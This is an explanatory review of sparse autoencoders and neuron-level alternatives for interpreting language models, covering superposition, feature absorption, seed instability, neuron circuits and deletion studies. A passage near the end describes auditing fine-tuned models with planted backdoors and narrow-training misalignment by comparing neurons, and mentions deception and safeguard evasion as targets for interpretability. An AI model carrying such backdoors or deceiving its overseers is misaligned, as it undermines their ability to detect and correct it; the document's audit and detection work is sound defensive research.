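# Alternatives to Sparse Autoencoders for Finding Interpretable Features in Neural Networks

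## Activations, features and what sparse autoencoders do

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. While a network processes a word or a patch of an image, it passes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers from layer to layer. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what these numbers represent. Much interpretability research tries to break such lists into a few parts that a person can understand. Since 2023, the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that represents each list as a combination of a few items from a very large learned vocabulary. Researchers have used SAEs to find recognisable concepts inside commercial language models. They have also measured ways in which SAEs fail, and these failures have drawn attention to other methods, some much older than the SAE.

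### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each vector, so after any layer the vector is the sum of its starting value and all the updates so far. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. An activation is the vector the network computes at one place for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 7 at the word "bridge".

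A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the steps as follows, with h for the residual stream:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

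W₁ and W₂ are matrices, tables of learned numbers. W₁ maps the vector to a longer one, from 768 entries to 3,072 in GPT-2 small. The function σ then acts on each entry separately. In the simplest case σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. W₂ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each of the 3,072 hidden entries is a neuron, and its activation is a single number. Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers together.

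### Features and superposition

A feature is a part of an activation proposed to represent one concept. It can be a neuron, a direction in activation space, or a multidimensional subspace. The word has no settled definition beyond that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and did not commit to any, though they leaned towards defining a feature as any property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition that the feature's activation must predict the concept, and changing that activation must change the behaviour associated with the concept.

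Neurons are a natural place to look for features because σ acts on each one separately. This makes the neuron axes different from other directions in the hidden layer, and training can favour features that line up with them. The residual stream has no such axes, since rotating it and the weights around it to match would leave the model unchanged. Even in hidden layers, however, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

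Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation. On this hypothesis a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how that could work. Draw three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store feature 1 with strength 2, the network holds the activation 2·d₁ = (2, 0). We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The three readings are 2, −1 and −1. The last two should be zero. This error, called interference, occurs because the directions overlap. A ReLU removes it here, leaving the correct values of 2, 0 and 0. But if features 1 and 2 are present together, with strengths 2 and 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87) and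 the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so feature 2 reads as zero even though it is present. If all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero.

The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that features are seldom present at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

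Storing features is easier than recovering them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features present at once to recover every combination. A procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. This is a reason to look for features with a nonlinear method.

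Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features are at right angles and each points halfway between the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although the features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without referring to neurons. Their definition requires that feature directions overlap and that a decoder exists that recovers the features. The success of SAEs does not prove superposition either, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, such methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

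### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is the sum of a few directions out of a great many, one would like to learn the directions and their strengths together. Neuroscientists studied this problem in the 1990s, under the name of sparse coding, for patches of natural images. An SAE solves it approximately with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer code z, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

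z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared distance between x and x̂ measures the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents, pushes most latents to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns, with no change in the output.

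The three arrows can serve as a miniature SAE. Use them as the rows of W_enc and as the columns of W_dec, set each encoder bias to −0.1 and the decoder bias to zero, and encode x = (1.9, 0.3). Before the ReLU the latents receive

1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8

−0.95 + 0.26 − 0.1 = −0.79

−0.95 − 0.26 − 0.1 = −1.31

After the ReLU, z = (1.8, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.18, for a loss of 0.28. The SAE now represents the activation as feature 1 with strength 1.8 and leaves a small remainder unexplained.

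Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

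SAEs differ mainly in the rule that determines which latents stay active. The ReLU form keeps every positive value, but its L1 penalty tends to make those values too small. The TopK form, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to models as large as GPT-4, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU form, which keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero.

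### Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

Some latents in an SAE's dictionary may be dead, meaning that they never activate over a long stretch of text, commonly 10 million tokens. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents grew with dictionary size, from 2% to 35% to 65%, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Dead latents have been the easiest SAE failure to fix through engineering. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that almost no latents stay dead when an auxiliary loss trains the dead ones to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss.

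The size of the dictionary also affects what the latents mean. In feature splitting, a latent for mathematics in a small SAE may be replaced in a larger one by separate latents for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, where one latent represents tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another represents those that begin with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, so splitting by itself does little harm, but it makes it hard to say which dictionary size, if any, gives the model's own concepts.

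Absorption is more troublesome, because inspecting the latent's strongest examples will not reveal it. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that looks like a detector for "starts with S". It is active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction leans slightly towards the "starts with S" direction (their cosine similarity is 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). That is about a fifth of the main latent's alignment, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. To check that the model depended on this, the researchers prompted it for the word's first letter and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent did far more damage than zeroing any other. Once they had deleted its S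 component, zeroing it had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They also reproduced it with four planted features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only alongside another. Language is full of such hierarchies (every pig is a mammal), so the problem is unlikely to be limited to spelling. In practice, absorption makes latents miss cases. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that detects 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. In the spelling experiments, no SAE matched a simple classifier trained on labelled examples.

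The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Two runs that differ only in the seed should agree if the latents are really parts of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of different runs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30% of them. For Pythia 160M, a small research model, SAEs with 32,000 latents shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one run had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions, so a clear meaning doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

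The rate varies a good deal with the set-up. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. They compared only decoder vectors, which is a looser test, and found that a latent had on average about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another run. The latents that almost never reappeared responded mostly to word fragments, punctuation and similar text. Deleting them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Together, the unstable latents spanned much the same subspace in every run. This suggests that an SAE finds much the same subspace each time but divides it into directions arbitrarily, which is a less serious fault than producing features the model doesn't have.

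A small group of latents does not fit that account. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. This happens because a few enormous entries of the residual stream can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If that direction is (1, 0), an SAE can rebuild it with one latent that points along it at strength 1, or with two latents, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each at strength 0.71, whose sideways parts cancel. The TopK rule favors neither solution as long as both fit within k, and different runs settle on different ones. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, because its strength is 1 while the pair's strengths add up to 1.41.

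This may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose earlier found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree better across seeds than TopK SAEs. When Delisle and Tan added the penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also worked, with 73% to 99.5% recurring in the affected models. These changes made the most important latents reproducible, but the shared fraction across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the general instability remained.

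These findings raise the question of identifiability, which is whether the data determine a single dictionary and set of codes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data must produce almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because for some dictionaries every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. They also give sufficient conditions, which are roughly that directions that occur together are close to perpendicular and that latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In practice, the dictionaries of their modified SAE approximately meet the first condition. Agreement between runs is necessary for finding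 the features that the network uses, but it is not sufficient, because two runs can produce the same wrong features.

Theorems about recovering the true features need stronger assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover them completely in the limit where two or more features almost never occur together, provided that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The three arrows meet this last condition. But an n-dimensional space can hold at most 2n such directions, and the superposition hypothesis requires many more. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case of more features than dimensions. Its assumptions include that each data point contains only a limited number of features and that there are at least as many data points as features.

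Researchers can measure how far SAEs fall short of these guarantees by planting the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them and three other types found almost none. The researchers then made a few features common and most of them rare, as in real text. The results showed that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones.

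### Faithful, interpretable and compact

A method for finding features has to meet three demands. It should be **faithful**, meaning that its output should match what the model computes. The direct test is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Measuring variance explained takes less compute but can be badly misleading. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

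The result should also be **interpretable**, meaning that a person or a language model can describe each part briefly and the description predicts when the part is active. Good interpretability scores do not establish faithfulness, since SAEs trained on random networks can also receive plausible descriptions. Finally, the result should be **compact**, with few parts needed for any one activation. The usual measure is L0, the average number of features active at once.

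Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe faithfulness and sparsity as being in tension, and sparsity has commonly stood in for interpretability. The word "short" shows that a dictionary can have some of these three properties without the others. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + t, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for everything else the model stores about the word, both of length 1 and at right angles. A dictionary with separate latents for s and t needs two active latents, with an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary that has absorbed s into the "short" latent needs only one, pointing along s + t, with a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but in the absorbed version the "starts with S" latent has an exception that no brief description would mention. Keeping the separate latents but leaving s out whenever "short" appears would also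 make the code compact, but the model would lose the word's first letter. SAE training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so it favors absorption.

The alternatives change different parts of this method. Some researchers interpret the model's neurons directly, or use factorisation and clustering methods that predate the SAE by decades. Others allow a feature to have more than one dimension, decompose a layer's computation instead of its activations, or use one code for several layers. Supervised methods start with a named concept and search for it, and a more recent family of methods translates activations directly into sentences. All of these approaches analyse a network that has already been trained, rather than training one to be interpretable from the start.

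## Reading the model's own neurons

The simplest alternative to an SAE is to interpret the activations of a transformer's MLP neurons directly. This requires no second network to train, so the features researchers find in a given model don't depend on an extra random seed. It also introduces no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model itself. Researchers can use the same method on every checkpoint saved during training, whereas an SAE would need retraining as the model changed.

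Most researchers had moved away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. In 2026 several papers and essays argued that the evidence for polysemanticity was weaker than it looked. Some of it came from measuring the wrong part of the MLP. Much of the rest came from looking at which inputs activate a neuron, but not at what the neuron then adds to the model's computation.

### How a gated neuron works

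Many recent language models use a kind of gated neuron called SwiGLU. Each neuron has three learned vectors, here called g, u and w. Given x, the normalised residual stream at one token, the neuron computes two numbers and multiplies them:

gate = g · x

up = u · x

a = SiLU(gate) × up

The activation is a, and the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies its input t by σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a factor between 0 and 1. Large positive inputs therefore pass through almost unchanged, and negative inputs give outputs between about −0.28 and 0.

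Take x = (2, 1), g = (0.5, 1), u = (−1, 0.5) and w = (0.3, −0.4). Then

gate = 1 + 1 = 2, and SiLU(2) = 2 × 0.88 = 1.76

up = −2 + 0.5 = −1.5

a = 1.76 × (−1.5) = −2.64

a × w = (−0.79, 1.06)

The gate is open here because it is positive, and the up-projection determines the sign of the activation. On another token with the same gate but an up-projection of 1.5, the neuron would add (0.79, −1.06), the exact opposite of what it adds here. With a gate of −2 and an up-projection of −1.5, the activation would be only 0.36, because a closed gate lets little through.

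A gated neuron pushes the residual stream along the same vector w for every token, but the size and sign of the push depend on the text. The inputs that cause a positive push may have little in common with those that cause a negative one, so researchers often describe the two sides separately, and some call them the neuron's poles. A description that mixes the two can make a neuron seem less coherent than it is.

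### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons it takes to account for a behaviour by looking for circuits, which are sets of connected internal units that together produce it. Earlier comparisons had found that circuits made of SAE latents were much smaller than circuits made of "neurons", but they used that word for the entries of the MLP's output, which come after the last matrix has mixed the hidden neurons together. One active neuron changes both output entries in the example above, and in Llama 3.1 8B one neuron can change all 4,096, so a cause located in a single neuron appears to involve thousands of units. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, since the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately.

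Their test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular and one with a plural subject, to find a circuit, and 40 more pairs to test it. In the test they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the preference for the right verb survived:

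faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Here "nothing" is the preference left when every neuron is set to its average. If the preference for the right verb is 5 units in the full model, 4.6 in the circuit and 1 for "nothing", faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and keeping the others, which should leave a preference no larger than "nothing".

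To find a circuit, researchers rank neurons by their effect on the output. Removing each neuron in turn would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. Most earlier work used integrated gradients, a method that moves an activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. Each step requires another backward pass through the model (ten in these experiments), and the result can be noisy in deep networks.

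Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs one backward pass. RelP multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient in a simplified model, where each nonlinear part is a fixed multiplier with the value it had on this input. In the worked example, σ(2) = 0.88 becomes a constant, leaving the product of 1.76 and −1.5. Giving each factor full credit for the product would assign −2.64 to both, for a total of −5.28, twice the actual activation. RelP halves the gradient, so each factor receives −1.32 and the total is correct. The total credit therefore stays the same as it passes back through the layers. Arora and colleagues use the simplified model only to rank the neurons, and they test the finished circuits on the original model.

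With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, came close to a perfect score on both tests, in a model with about 459,000 neurons. Neurons also did well without paired sentences, which matters because researchers seldom have a matching sentence for behaviour they find in ordinary text.

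The comparison does not rule out a better dictionary. The SAEs came from a public collection called Llama Scope and were trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, but not on the hidden activations, where neurons did so well. But the test favored the SAEs in one respect, because it allowed a circuit to include an SAE's reconstruction error as a unit, and this error can contain anything the dictionary missed.

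Agreement is also a simple behaviour, so Arora and colleagues tried a task that requires two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation, they found 257 neurons that strongly affected the answer. An earlier project had already given each neuron an automatic description, chosen from 20 candidates by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that earlier work found in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, a learned method that covers several layers at once.

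Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, usually in the way the group's label suggests. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. They also tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of the same kind. Changing that neuron's activation alone made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of them.

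This is good evidence that some individual neurons have a specific, recognisable role in a computation. It is weaker evidence that neurons explain the whole computation, because the researchers hand-picked the 23 for their clear descriptions and knew from the earlier work which groups to expect. Some labels are also loose. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group is "words ending in 'un'".

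### Another explanation for polysemantic neurons

Even if a few hundred neurons can account for a behaviour, a person still has to understand them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable and that researchers had misread the best-known counterexamples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of those counterexamples, presents this conclusion as a working hypothesis.

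One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition were the cause, the pairing would be arbitrary, and knowing which concepts share a neuron would reveal almost nothing about how the network works. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the pairing is not arbitrary, although later layers still have to distinguish cats from cars.

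Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They inferred that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, and that later neurons would recover it from there. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination, so there is no sign that the network stored anything there. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

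Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons respond to specific cars. One would not expect this if a shortage of neurons forced the network to combine unrelated concepts.

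The essay attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one pattern, then also to related patterns, then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

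Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Two studies from 2023 found neurons much less interpretable. In one, of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable even by the most generous measure. The studies used different models and criteria, so comparing their results does not show how much neurons have changed.

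The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. The essay describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and of steam engines. One reader might call this a single job with offshoots, and another might call it two or three. Cammarata acknowledges this and adds that the figure depends on how far down into the weak activations one looks. Chris Potts of Stanford University told reporters that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. The retrained image networks are stronger evidence than a hunch, but they cover only one family of image classifiers. The essay's figures for language models come from preliminary audits.

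Superposition could also persist in a network where many neurons each represent one clear concept, because other concepts might be represented only as patterns across several neurons. Counting the concepts each neuron represents would miss those patterns. Deleting most of the neurons' activity is a better test, because it shows how much of the model's performance depends on the activity that remains.

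### Strong activations, modes and descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. They found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

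Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron's strong activations and which later ones it affects through them. They grouped the activations that work the same way and called each group a mode. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for the great majority of their causal effect, and the rest have only a few. Clustering can find groups in almost any data, so the paper also uses random directions as a baseline.

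Texts about different subjects can belong to one mode if the network handles them in the same way, so a mode is not quite the same as a concept. This is a reasonable choice for explaining how a network works, but saying that a neuron has one mode is a weaker claim than saying it responds to one topic. The proportion of single-mode neurons therefore does not refute studies that counted topics.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

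- **Detection.** A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron and put the predicted values in its place. Where the neuron is strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that any replacement could have undone.
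- **Input synthesis.** Using the description, a model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most informative because it measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the model uses. Detection against random text is fairly easy because most text has nothing to do with Colorado, so even a vague description would rule most of it out. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Input synthesis shows that the description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but the description could omit other triggers.

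In these results, the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely a description can predict it. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at least, the activations that are easiest to describe are therefore also the ones the model relies on most. DeepMind (2018) had found that in image classifiers, neurons with an obvious preference, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than confusing ones. If the same were true of language models, researchers who study interpretable neurons might be explaining the parts that matter least. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

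### What a neuron adds

Since w is fixed, researchers can also interpret a neuron through its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, did this at Anthropic with the J-lens, a readout that describes an internal vector by the output words it promotes. One of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks polysemantic, and its automatic description does not mention the name John. The sign matters here too, because the gate is open only when the activation is negative. The neuron therefore adds −w, and interpreting w itself would give the wrong direction.

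Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three common objections to studying neurons, the most familiar being that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is compatible with the older finding that neurons are active on many unrelated inputs, because it concerns what a neuron adds in each case. However, the result depends on the J-lens, which describes what a neuron adds using output words and may miss information that the model uses internally but would not express in a word.

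Another objection is that layers might represent concepts differently, so that the same neuron output would mean one thing in layer 5 and another in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this holds generally, researchers can compare neurons from different layers without first learning a translation between the layers.

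The remaining objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap largely confirmed this, finding that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can still read the fact, though only by looking at many neurons together.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. An AI agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readouts. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so neurons are most attractive when there are no labels.

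Neurons did relatively better at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. The usual method is to add a direction learned from examples. A neuron's w can already serve as that direction, and Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods.

Neurons are also useful for auditing fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of data, changes a model's weights but leaves its neurons in place, so an auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Shone and Dunlap tried this on models with planted faults. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, and others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The comparison helped them find the neurons behind the planted behaviour. An auditor using an SAE would first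 have to check that a dictionary trained on the original model still fitted the new one.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the deletion test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token uses the whole MLP, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

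In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number that the model needed rose steeply:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
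| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For someone who wants to understand a prediction, the number of neurons matters more than the share. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token in the one layer they covered. Neurons therefore look much less compact, though the comparison is rough because the SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

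The study also revises the original figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%, in the experts that the router chose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left all of its neurons in place. Counting those, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same limit.

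Some of the selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router. If a router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the expert's neurons will look specialised regardless of what they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study does not include this test for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

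Part of the rise may come from the limit of a 2.9% increase in loss, which is stricter for larger models. They usually start with a lower loss, so the same percentage permits a smaller absolute error. The rise may also matter less for most investigations, which concern one behaviour, because the deletion test covers everything that affects a prediction, including grammar, topic and style. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to explain the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and the 23-model study does not contradict that.

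### Unfamiliar text and complex behaviour

Whether a neuron appears to have one job also depends on the text researchers test it on. Shone and Dunlap say the field turned away from neurons partly because of earlier evidence that explanations of them change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) applies this point to the Goodfire results. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that produce such behaviour. The author calls for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and similar instructions, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The author also proposes that an explanation should at least predict the model's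 behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

The audits by Shone and Dunlap partly answer this objection, since the planted behaviours were hidden and unusual. But each of those models had a known original to compare it with. An auditor looking for a fault that arose during a model's main training has no clean version, and would have to recognise the fault from the neurons alone.

Complex behaviour is harder to interpret this way. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Starting with 1,000 neurons for subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. If choosing between "is" and "are" takes that many, a circuit for a long chain of reasoning or an attempt to deceive could be far too large for anyone to read. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has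 a similar complaint about the whole field. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

The main reply is to automate the reading. Arora and colleagues have since built a system that traces circuits, groups their neurons and describes the groups, and they say it largely overcomes the difficulty. But if the useful unit is a cluster of neurons rather than a single neuron, researchers need a rule for forming clusters, and their choice of rule can affect the explanation much as the choice of dictionary does with an SAE.

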